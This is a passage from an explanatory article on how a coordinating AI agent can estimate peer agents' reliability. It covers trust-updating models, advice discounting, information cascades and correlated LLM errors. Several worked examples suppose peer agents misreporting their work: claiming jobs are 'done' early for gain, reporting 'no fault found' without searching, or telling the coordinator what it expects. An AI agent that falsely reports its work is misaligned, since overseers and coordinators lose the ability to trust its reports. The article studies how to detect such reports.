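If the peer had the same expertise but no bias, "done" would have a likelihood ratio of 12 instead of 2.4, and the coordinator's belief would rise to 84 per cent instead of 50. The bias does not change how much the coordinator should believe a report of "not done", because a peer biased towards "done" says "not done" only when it is reporting impartially.

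People seem to reason in a similar way. In Young and de‐Wit's first study, 145 participants read six short dialogues in which one character tells another what a source has said about a new government policy. The source was a construction worker or the head of a policy institute, and supported the government, the opposition or neither. Participants then judged what the listener should believe. The model's predictions explained 95 per cent of the variation in average beliefs between conditions. Sources were more persuasive when they spoke against their own side, an effect that models including only expertise and honesty cannot explain.

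The second study tested whether people can also infer a source's bias from its record. The 724 participants learned what neutral experts had found about a tax policy, saw what a newspaper said about it, and then saw the newspaper's claim about a crime policy. The model predicted their beliefs about the crime policy fairly well (a correlation of 0.51) and their views of which way the newspaper leaned slightly better (0.58). It was much worse at predicting how biased (0.16) or how expert (0.38) they thought the newspaper was. Young and de‐Wit suggest that people find these two qualities hard to rate. People usually think of bias as favouring one side, so it is hard to say how biased a source is in general, and to rate its expertise they must imagine how accurate it would be without its bias. Both studies used invented countries, so they don't show how people treat sources they know and have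 feelings about.

A coordinator that keeps separate counts of a peer's reports on complete and incomplete jobs can weight the next report correctly without knowing why some reports are wrong. The cause matters when circumstances change, because a bias towards reporting "done" might disappear if the peer no longer gained from finishing early, while a lack of skill would remain.

### Do people give advice too little weight?

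Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to build. Some of this asymmetry is arithmetical, because a trusted adviser's mistake changes the estimate of their reliability more than another success does.

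Researchers usually measure discounting by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 if people ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them one estimate for each date, each from a different student, and let them revise their own. In his sample question, a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser says 1830. Equal weights would give 1867 or 1868, within two years of the correct answer, 1869. The students' average weight of advice was 0.27, which would give 1885 here.

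*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which covered 17,296 people, found that people moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisers described as poor, 37 per cent towards those described neutrally and 48 per cent towards those described as good. People therefore respond to quality, but they give even good advisers slightly less than half the weight. The loss from underweighting advice grows when several people give it. According to Yaniv (2012), people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. With eight independent advisers as accurate as oneself, one's own opinion should get only a ninth of the weight.

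Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the evidence behind their own opinion but not the adviser's. This fits his finding that people who knew more about a question gave advice less weight. But *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* notes that people also discount advice in novel situations, where they have hardly more evidence for their own view than for the adviser's. They discount it even when it comes before the question, so they can't simply be sticking to their first answer.

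Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports that people do not consistently underweight new information in general, but do underweight other people's opinions. This suggests caution about sources rather than a general difficulty with updating beliefs. Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that they also live outside the laboratory, where trusting too much can be very harmful.

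*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that discounting advice is an error. In the study, 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 rounds each, and learned the correct answer after every round. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the average weight on their advice should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.36.

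In a second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's. The average weight on advice was 0.35, so ignorance of the advisers' records can't explain the discounting. Discounting was most harmful with the best advisers. In the first experiment, participants recognised that one adviser was more accurate than they were, yet their final answers were right 12 percentage points less often than if they had made the best use of its advice. They also made too little use of the adviser's confidence in particular answers, and advisers that were always confident influenced them too much.

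The two sides are partly answering different questions. Zonca and colleagues' participants had nothing to fear from their advisers, so discounting was a mistake in that task, even if the habit behind it protects people elsewhere. Yaniv's explanation shows why people discount advice, but it doesn't justify doing so when the adviser has a good record on similar questions. If an adviser has been right 18 times out of 20, its unseen reasons must usually have been good. Seeing those reasons could help a listener spot the exceptions, but a listener who can't see them has no reason to trust the adviser less than its record warrants.

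An AI agent should therefore count its doubts about a peer only once, in its estimate of the peer's reliability. If the peer's record is short, old or from another task, the methods above already give its report less weight. If the agent then moves only a third of the way towards the result because the report came from somebody else, it makes the same mistake as the participants who watched the dots.

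## Can an agent learn who is reliable if it never sees the outcome?

The peer that was moving the customer database had 20 checked reports. Suppose instead that nobody had ever checked its reports. The coordinator would then have only the peer's reports and its own beliefs about the job.

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways a listener can revise its trust in a source. The listener can compare the source's reports with results it learns later, which is outcome-based updating, or with what it already believes, which is belief-based updating.

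The previous section's estimates from checked reports depended on outcomes, and groups can learn whom to trust in a similar way. In Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulations in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, agents learned to defer to good performers by gradually giving more weight to peers who outperformed them. They learned faster when they shared information about reputations.

However, outcomes are not always available. A court hears a witness in one case and may never learn what happened. As von Sydow and colleagues point out, outcome-based updating also treats the later result as certain, though it may not be. An agent that learned from the faulty grader in the DeepMind experiment would have counted false proofs as successes.

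A listener who doesn't see outcomes can assume that every source is moderately reliable and never revise that assumption. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, set this reliability at 0.66, on the grounds that people would hardly bother to communicate if they weren't right more often than wrong. The alternative is belief-based updating, in which the listener also revises their trust in a source according to how well its claims fit what they already believe. Under this method, someone who hears from a stranger that the Earth is flat should believe it very slightly more and trust the stranger less.

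### Olsson's model

The philosopher Erik Olsson turned this idea into an influential model in 2011. Each source has a reliability x, which is the same for true and false claims. The listener doesn't know x, so it has a distribution τ(x) over the possible values. The average of this distribution, E, is the listener's trust. If the listener thinks a claim has probability P and the source reports "true", the new belief is

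new P = E × P / (E × P + (1 − E) × (1 − P))

This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of E / (1 − E). The new trust distribution is

new τ(x) = τ(x) × (x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P)) / (E × P + (1 − E) × (1 − P))

The second equation adjusts the plausibility of each value of x according to how likely a source with that reliability was to send the report. If the source says a claim is true but the listener thinks it is probably false, low values of x become more plausible, because a source that is often wrong was more likely to send that report.

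Suppose the coordinator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the database move is complete, and its trust in the peer follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, which has an average of 0.67. If the peer reports "done", the coordinator's belief that the move is complete rises to 46 per cent (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.23)), and its average trust in the peer falls to 0.62.

If the coordinator could check the report, its trust in the peer would rise to 0.75 for a correct report and fall to 0.50 for a wrong one. Since it can't check, it averages the two figures, weighted by its new belief about whether the report is correct, and 0.46 × 0.75 + 0.54 × 0.50 is 0.62. In effect, it records 46 per cent of a success and 54 per cent of a failure. The peer loses trust even if the move is complete, because the coordinator did not expect it to be.

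### How early beliefs decide who is trusted

Suppose the peer runs a fresh test of the database every hour and reports "done" five times. The table shows the results of Olsson's equations after each report, for a coordinator that starts at 30 per cent and a more doubtful one that starts at 10 per cent.

| "Done" reports so far | Belief, starting at 30% | Trust | Belief, starting at 10% | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
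| 0 | 30% | 0.67 | 10% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 46% | 0.62 | 18% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.61 | 21% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.62 | 19% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.66 | 14% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.71 | 8% | 0.31 |

After two reports, the first coordinator treats the move as probably complete, so further reports of "done" raise its trust. By then, the doubtful coordinator's trust has fallen below 0.50. It now expects the peer to be wrong more often than right, so it takes the third "done" as evidence that the move is not complete. The two coordinators started with the same trust in the peer and received the same five reports, but one ends up almost convinced that the move is complete and the other doubts it more than at the start.

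Some of this gap arises because the model treats the new belief and the new trust as unrelated after each report, although the report has linked them. If the move is complete, the peer has been right every time, and if it isn't, the peer has been wrong every time. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) therefore describes Olsson's listener as a naive Bayesian. A full calculation, which keeps belief and trust linked, gives the five reports a combined likelihood ratio of 6. That would raise the first coordinator's belief to 72 per cent and the doubtful one's to 40.

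The full calculation is harder to use because the listener must remember every report and start again from its original beliefs each time. Merdes and colleagues doubt that real listeners could do this. They also object that the calculation's answer about a claim depends only on the listener's initial trust, so revising that trust doesn't change the answer. The revised trust could still affect how the listener treats the peer's next claim.

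The shortcut also makes the order of reports matter. Suppose a coordinator starts out 50 per cent confident that a job is done, and the peer's tests report "done" four times and then "not done" four times, although nothing about the job has changed. Under Olsson's equations, the coordinator ends at 66 per cent. If the four "not done" reports come first, it ends at 34 per cent. A coordinator whose trust in the peer never changed would return to 50 per cent in both cases.

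### Is an unreliable source random or systematically wrong?

In an earlier model, which Bovens and Hartmann published in 2003, a source is either perfectly reliable or completely random. The listener thinks the source is reliable with probability R. A random source reports "true" with probability a, whatever the facts. After a "true" report,

new P = P × (R + (1 − R) × a) / (P × (R + (1 − R) × a) + (1 − P) × (1 − R) × a)

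new R = P × R / (P × R + (1 − R) × a)

If R is one third and a is one half, the peer has a 0.67 chance of being right, as before. Its first "done" again raises the coordinator's belief from 30 to 46 per cent. R falls from 0.33 to 0.23, so the peer's chance of being right next time falls to 0.62. The first step therefore matches Olsson's.

The models give different results when a doubtful listener hears the same report repeatedly. If the coordinator that started at 10 per cent applies Bovens and Hartmann's equations after each report, its belief rises to 23 per cent and stalls there, because by then it is nearly sure that the peer is random and further reports hardly affect its belief. In Olsson's model, its belief falls to 8 per cent because it starts to treat the peer's reports as evidence for the opposite.

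The two models also treat contradictions differently. Suppose the peer reports "done", then "not done", then "done" about a job that hasn't changed. In Bovens and Hartmann's original model, the listener considers all the reports together. A perfectly reliable source could not have sent all three, so the listener concludes that the peer is reporting at random and returns to its original belief. Olsson's model allows for a peer that is usually but not always right, which describes most AI agents better.

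Olsson's model can also represent a source that consistently lies, but allowing for this can lead a listener to see lies where there are none. Merdes and colleagues note that if few sources are systematic liars, ruling out the possibility may make beliefs more accurate overall.

Repeated falsehoods can also be explained by bias. Young and de‐Wit ask readers to imagine a politician who keeps defending their own party's disastrous policies. If the party then passes a successful policy, models based on reliability or honesty predict that the politician will probably criticise it, whereas most people would expect the politician to praise it. Similarly, a peer that has reported "done" for several unfinished jobs may be biased towards "done", in which case reversing its reports would be a mistake.

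Bovens and Hartmann's model can represent this peer if a is 1, meaning that an unreliable source always says "done". The first "done" then raises the coordinator's belief from 30 to only 39 per cent, while R falls from 0.33 to 0.13. But the coordinator must choose a value for a before it starts, so it needs some idea of how unreliable peers behave.

### Does updating trust make beliefs more accurate?

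*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to compare ways of estimating the quality of evidence. Each agent worked alone and received ten reports about one claim from a single source. Some agents updated their trust using Olsson's equations, starting from Beta(2,1), while others kept it at 0.66. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and how often the claim was true, and ran 1,000 simulations for each of the 441 combinations.

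When agents started undecided about the claim, those that updated their trust were about as accurate as those that didn't, and slightly less accurate when the source was highly reliable. Merdes and colleagues later added agents that applied Bovens and Hartmann's equations after each report, and got almost the same result.

Fixed trust does well because a listener can misjudge the strength of its evidence and still reach the right answer, provided it knows which way the evidence points and the reports are independent. Suppose a source is right 80 per cent of the time, and eight of its ten reports call a claim true. A listener that assumes the source is right two thirds of the time would go from 50 to 98 per cent confidence in the claim. If it knew the correct figure, it would be almost certain, but the extra confidence would seldom change its decision.

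None of these agents recognised sources that were usually wrong. They began by trusting the source, so consistent false reports first convinced them of the falsehood and then seemed to confirm that the source was reliable. Starting with a trust of 0.50 would not have helped Olsson's agents, because reports would then not have changed their beliefs.

Agents that used Olsson's equations estimated the source's reliability better when they knew how often claims of this kind were true, especially if such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. They also handled unreliable sources better than agents with fixed trust. But they made large errors in many conditions. When the source was highly reliable and claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, they did worse than agents with fixed trust, because they relied so much on their expectations that they virtually ignored the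 reports. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a page that provides the simulation code, similarly describes the strategy as one that fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough.

### Faster agreement and lasting division

Communication complicates this further, because agents report their revised beliefs to others. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents over 50 steps. The agents started out undecided about a claim that was always true. At each step, an agent had a 10 per cent chance of receiving direct evidence, and an agent more than 80 per cent sure of its view had a 25 per cent chance of sharing that view. For comparison, each agent had a "shadow" that received the same direct evidence but never communicated.

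When direct evidence was right 66 per cent of the time, communicating agents that updated their trust were closest to the truth after about 20 steps. Communicating agents with fixed trust came next, followed by the two kinds of isolated agents. The communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook those that updated. In some runs, the updating agents had split into stable groups with opposite beliefs, because they had come to treat reports from the other group as evidence for their own beliefs. Von Sydow and colleagues expect that isolated agents with fixed trust would eventually do best of all, but they did not run the simulation long enough to check. With highly reliable evidence, groups did not split this way and all four kinds of agents moved towards the truth.

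Hahn and colleagues (2024) measured these divisions in networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents. Direct evidence was right 55, 66 or 75 per cent of the time, and each result came from 100 runs of 50 steps. They counted a group as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and another was equally sure that it was false.

Isolated agents with fixed trust never polarised. Communication and trust updating each caused some polarisation on its own, and together they could cause more than the sum of their separate effects. Polarisation increased with the size of the network and was more common when the evidence was poor. Communication had far more influence than trust updating, but updating trust brought surprisingly little gain in accuracy to offset the harm.

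Communication can also make a group's decisions worse while its members become more accurate. In *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018) had networks of 4 to 100 agents vote on whether a claim was true. When direct evidence was right 55 per cent of the time, communication made individual agents more accurate but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote by almost 20 percentage points, even in the largest networks. Here too, whether agents updated their trust made virtually no difference.

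The simulated agents had no loyalties, wishes or reasons to deceive. A group of AI agents could therefore split into camps that distrust each other even though every member is trying to be accurate. But the simulated agents considered only one claim. Agents that work on many claims have more chances to find that a distrusted peer is right about something they can check.

### People also judge sources by what they say

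In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people update their trust in this way. Participants read short scenarios and gave ratings from 0 to 10. In one, a man called Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended a remedy for a severe cough. The remedy was either one most people would expect (plenty to drink) or an unexpected one (valium).

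| What participants rated | Source or claim | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, after learning who made it | Reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| The claim, after learning who made it | Unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| The source, after reading the claim | Expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| The source, after reading the claim | Unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The figures are average changes in rating. In the first sample, 99 people rated claims and 131 rated sources, and most were recruited through a Swedish university. The second sample consisted of two groups of 79 people recruited online. Expected claims made sources seem more reliable in both samples. Unexpected claims clearly lowered trust in the first sample, but the result in the second was inconclusive.

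Participants also believed claims less after hearing them from unreliable sources. This fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which an unreliable source should have no effect. But bias may partly explain this. A drug addict might want others to think that valium is a good medicine, so participants could have discounted the recommendation without thinking that addicts are usually wrong.

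In another experiment, researchers never mentioned reliability to the 416 participants. Participants read an expected or an unexpected claim, then an unrelated claim from the same source, and rated only the second. For example, after recommending a cough remedy, Michael said that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants rated the second claim 0.64 points higher if the first had been expected. Comparisons with people who read only the second claim were inconclusive, so it isn't clear whether expected claims raised trust, unexpected claims lowered it, or both.

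These experiments show that people revise their trust in the direction the models predict. They don't show that people follow either set of equations, or that doing so made them more accurate. Because they involved one or two claims at a time, they also can't show whether people's trust spirals upwards or downwards over many reports.

### The case for and against

The main argument for belief-based updating is that keeping trust fixed also looks irrational. If a peer reports that a 200-gigabyte database moved in two seconds, a coordinator with fixed trust would take the peer's next report just as seriously as before. Yet that report conflicts with what the coordinator knows about databases, which is surely some evidence that the peer is confused.

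A Bayesian can also doubt the source of a message. Ordinary Bayesian updating depends only on the likelihood ratio, so a signal that appears in 80 per cent of true cases and 20 per cent of false ones changes belief as much as one that appears in 0.8 and 0.2 per cent. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) prove that someone who breaks this rule but keeps the other Bayesian properties can still be described as a Bayesian who is uncertain about how the signal arises.

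Speed can also be valuable. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of a tiger in the forest, where people need to become confident quickly enough to retreat. A coordinator that must decide by six o'clock may prefer a method that is better early on, even if it is worse in the long run. But the early advantage was an average over many runs, and a coordinator can't tell whether its own run will go wrong.

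The main argument against the method is that it is circular. The coordinator uses its own belief to judge a peer, then uses that judgement to decide how much the peer's claim should change that belief. If the original belief is wrong, the coordinator may distrust the peers that could correct it. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can accurately estimate a source's reliability without some outside information about how often the source has been right.

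Both arguments can be correct. A surprising report should lower trust somewhat, as it does even in the full calculation. But the simulations show that repeating this step many times on the same uncertain belief does not dependably reveal who is reliable.

### When is the agent's own knowledge a good yardstick?

An agent's knowledge is more useful when it covers many claims and the agent knows how accurate it is. Suppose the coordinator has made its own guess about each of several hundred past jobs, and checks on other jobs have shown that such guesses are right 90 per cent of the time. If a peer is right with probability r and its mistakes are unrelated to the coordinator's, the two will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

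share of jobs on which they agree = 0.9 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r)

If the coordinator and the peer agree on 74 per cent of jobs, the peer's reliability is about 0.80. The coordinator can estimate this without learning the outcome of any job the peer reported on, but it needed outcomes from other jobs to find out how accurate its own guesses were.

The method quickly loses power as the coordinator's knowledge gets worse. If the coordinator's guesses are right only 60 per cent of the time, it would agree with a perfect peer on 60 per cent of jobs and with a peer that tosses a coin on 50 per cent. It would need well over ten times as many reports to tell these two peers apart as it would with guesses that were right 90 per cent of the time.

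The formula can also help detect shared mistakes. If the coordinator is right 90 per cent of the time and the peer's mistakes are unrelated to its own, the two should not agree on much more than 90 per cent of jobs, even if the peer is always right. A peer that agrees 99 per cent of the time probably makes the same mistakes, perhaps because it runs on the same base model or has learned to give the answers the coordinator expects.

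In the payment update example, agreement can mislead the coordinator, which expects "no fault found" because it knows that 80 per cent of updates are sound. Suppose a peer reports this for ten different updates without searching any of them. In Olsson's model, the coordinator's trust in the peer rises from 0.67 to 0.90. The peer's next "no fault found" would then raise the coordinator's confidence in an update from 80 to 97 per cent, although the report carries no information. If a peer instead found a real flaw in the first update, the coordinator's trust in that peer would fall to 0.58.

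In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the result depends on what the coordinator assumes about unreliable peers. If it assumes they choose each report by tossing a coin, ten clean reports raise the probability that the peer is reliable from 33 to 98 per cent. If it assumes they always write "no fault found", the same reports lower the probability to 5 per cent, because a reliable peer would probably have found a flaw by then. The second assumption is much more sensible for a search that a peer can easily skip, but the coordinator can't learn from the ten reports which assumption is right.

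The coordinator can therefore use what it knows to judge the peer if that knowledge comes from evidence the peer did not supply and covers both sound and flawed updates. For example, if the coordinator knows from its own tests that three of the ten updates contain flaws, ten clean reports would show that the peer missed all three. If it knows only that most updates are sound, it will reward any peer that reports updates as sound. When a peer reports a flaw, the coordinator should check the report rather than judge it by how surprising it is, since checking is easy.

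## Does agreement among peers show that they are right?

A coordinator that knows too little to judge a single peer can still compare the answers of several. Suppose two agents must each say which of four recent code changes caused a fault, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong changes, both will be right in 49 cases out of 100. Both will be wrong in nine, and in three of those they will name the same wrong change. They will therefore agree in 52 cases and be right in 49 of them, or 94 per cent.

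Agreement is good evidence here because mistaken agents usually choose different answers. If one wrong change is so tempting that every mistaken agent names it, two agents that agree are right only 84 per cent of the time (49 out of 58). If the second agent is an exact copy of the first, the two always agree and are right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

### Estimating answers and reliabilities together

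Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their method estimates the answers, uses them to estimate how reliable each observer is, uses those reliabilities to improve the answers, and repeats the last two steps.

For example, three agents trace four faults, each to one of four code changes called W, X, Y and Z.

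| Fault | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W | W | W |
| 2 | X | X | Z | X |
| 3 | Y | W | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z | X | W | None |

The loop can start by using each answer's share of the vote as its probability, so X has a probability of 2/3 for fault 2, and Z, X and W have 1/3 each for fault 4. An agent's reliability is the average probability of the answers it gave. This is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.67 for agent 1 and 0.58 for each of the others.

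The next step turns each reliability r into a weight. If a mistaken agent is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong changes, the weight is

3 × r / (1 − r)

which gives 6 for agent 1 and 4.2 for the others. The score of an answer is the product of the weights of all the agents that gave it, or 1 if none did. For fault 4, Z scores 6, X and W score 4.2 each, and Y scores 1, so the probability of Z is 6 / 15.4, or 39 per cent. The loop then recalculates the reliabilities from the new probabilities.

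| Round | Reliability of agent 1 | Reliability of agents 2 and 3 | Probability that Z caused fault 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 60% |

A vote could not settle fault 4, but the loop gives more weight to agent 1's answer because that agent sided with the majority on the other three. After many more rounds, the loop's estimate of agent 1's reliability would reach 100%, which four faults can't justify. Real applications need far more questions, and a beta prior like the one used earlier for short records also helps.

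This simplified version gives each agent a single reliability. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the full method, which estimates, for each possible true answer, how often each source gives each answer. It can therefore show that a peer says "done" too readily, without anybody checking a job.

All of this assumes that the sources' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption in the model. Suppose agents 2 and 3 were copies that gave the same answer for every fault, and agent 1 agreed with them only on the first. Because the copies agree with each other, the first round would rate them at 0.75 and agent 1 at 0.50, and later rounds would widen the gap, even if the copies were wrong about the other three faults.

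### When later agents repeat earlier ones

Agents can also lose their independence by reading each other's conclusions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everybody reasons correctly.

Suppose agents decide one after another whether an update is safe. Before any testing, the update is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each agent runs a private test that is right 70 per cent of the time. Later agents see earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

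The first agent follows its test result. If it says "safe" and the second agent's result is also "safe", the second agent says "safe" too. If the second agent's result is "unsafe", the evidence is balanced, and in the model the agent tosses a coin. If the first two verdicts are both "safe", the third agent knows that the first result was "safe" and that the second probably was too, so it should say "safe" even if its own result is "unsafe". Later agents therefore learn nothing about the third agent's result from its verdict, so the fourth agent and every agent after it are in the same position as the third, which is called an information cascade.

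If each test is right with probability p, the chance that the eventual cascade is correct is

p × (p + 1) / (2 × (1 − p + p²))

If each agent's own test is right 70 per cent of the time, a cascade, in which agents copy earlier choices whatever their own tests show, settles on the right answer 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than one agent's test. There is a 79 per cent chance that a cascade has begun by the third agent. A hundred agents could therefore agree unanimously and still have a one in four chance of being wrong, although counting their hundred test results would almost certainly have given the right answer.

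The obvious remedy is for agents to pass on their evidence along with their verdicts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later work, compares agents that see only others' actions with agents that also see the private signals behind them. The second group keeps accumulating information and eventually settles on the right choice. It can also help if agents report an exact probability instead of "safe" or "unsafe". An agent's own test usually shifts that probability a little, so later agents can still learn from that test.

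The order of speaking also matters, because if the best-informed agent goes first, everyone else may just follow it. According to the review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which stopped junior judges from copying senior ones. A coordinator can go further by collecting every peer's verdict before showing any to the others.

Agents that trust their own evidence too much can also improve a group's decisions, because others can learn more from their verdicts about what they found. The participants who watched moving dots made more mistakes because they discounted advice, but this habit might help those who learn from them later. An agent can offer the same benefit without making a worse decision if it decides with all the evidence and reports its private result separately.

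Cascades also appear among language models. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, created populations of agents from each of 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some populations saw how many recommendations each song already had. When these populations also saw the songs in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents choosing independently did, for all 13 models.

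In an earlier experiment with people, later choices moved closer to independent judgement in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no consistent correction, though reasoning models herded less. The comparison is loose because the people listened to real music and chose what to download. Liking a song is also a matter of taste, so the experiment doesn't show how often cascades would lead agents to a false answer.

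### When agents share their mistakes

Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, and a coordinator that ignores this can become far too confident. In the payment example, a single report of "no fault found" has a likelihood ratio of 3.8 and raises the coordinator's confidence from 80 to 94 per cent. If five peers sent that report and their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 3.8⁵, or about 792, and the chance of a flaw would fall to about 1 in 3,200. If the five reports were perfect copies, the combined ratio would still be 3.8 and the chance of a flaw would be about 1 in 16. A coordinator that treats the copies as independent therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 200.

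Most agents lie somewhere between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of agents and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Five agents count as five votes if they are independent (φ = 0) but as one vote if they are perfect copies (φ = 1).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of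 the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the panel's overall shortfall.

Several other studies have also found that models' errors overlap strongly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90 per cent of the time. In forecasting,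 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and also concluded that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

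Asking one model repeatedly is even less like asking independent witnesses. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) asked models each question 50 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the relationship was weak. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on about three quarters of the difficult science questions, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong.

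### Does it help to ask a model from another developer?

A coordinator that wants independent opinions might choose peers from different developers. This makes their errors less correlated, but it may not do much to stop them accepting the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula. If two models wrongly accept shares p and q of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

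p × q + ρ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Replacing one model with another that makes half as many errors, while the correlation stays at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3 per cent. In this example, the second model's accuracy matters more than its origin.

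Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 models. When they used one method to read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family. But both models in a pair accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 per cent when they came from the same family. With a second method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs within a family. It is still reasonable to prefer a model from a different developer when two candidates are equally accurate.

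Correlations between pairs also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that the correlations between pairs would predict. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. No vote or choice among these models' answers, however weighted, could have solved those problems.

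A coordinator can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. A coordinator could similarly ask peers, in separate conversations, whether a function handles expired cards correctly and whether it mishandles them. The test would miss peers that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

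### Counting copies as one vote

If agents on the same base model repeat the same mistakes, a natural correction is to have them share a single vote. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested this with 13 agents on five base models. Six agents ran on Llama 3.2, four on Qwen2.5, and one each on Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. Some agents used different instructions or looked up documents, but these changes often made little difference. The Llama agents were the largest group but also the least accurate on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. They were right only 43 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 per cent for the Qwen agents.

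Berti-Equille's method adds a weight for each agent to the simplified Dawid-Skene loop. In its simplest version, the weight is 1 divided by the number of agents on the same base model, so each Llama agent has a sixth of a vote. The loop raises each agent's likelihood to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. If five copies each have a likelihood ratio of 3.8 and a weight of 1/5, their combined ratio is 3.8, which is correct for perfect copies.

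The table shows how often each method gave the right answer. SciQ and ARC contain school science questions, and TruthfulQA uses popular misconceptions as wrong answers.

| Method | MMLU (160 questions) | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.624 | 0.969 | 0.650 | 0.847 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.500 | 0.969 | 0.551 | 0.840 |
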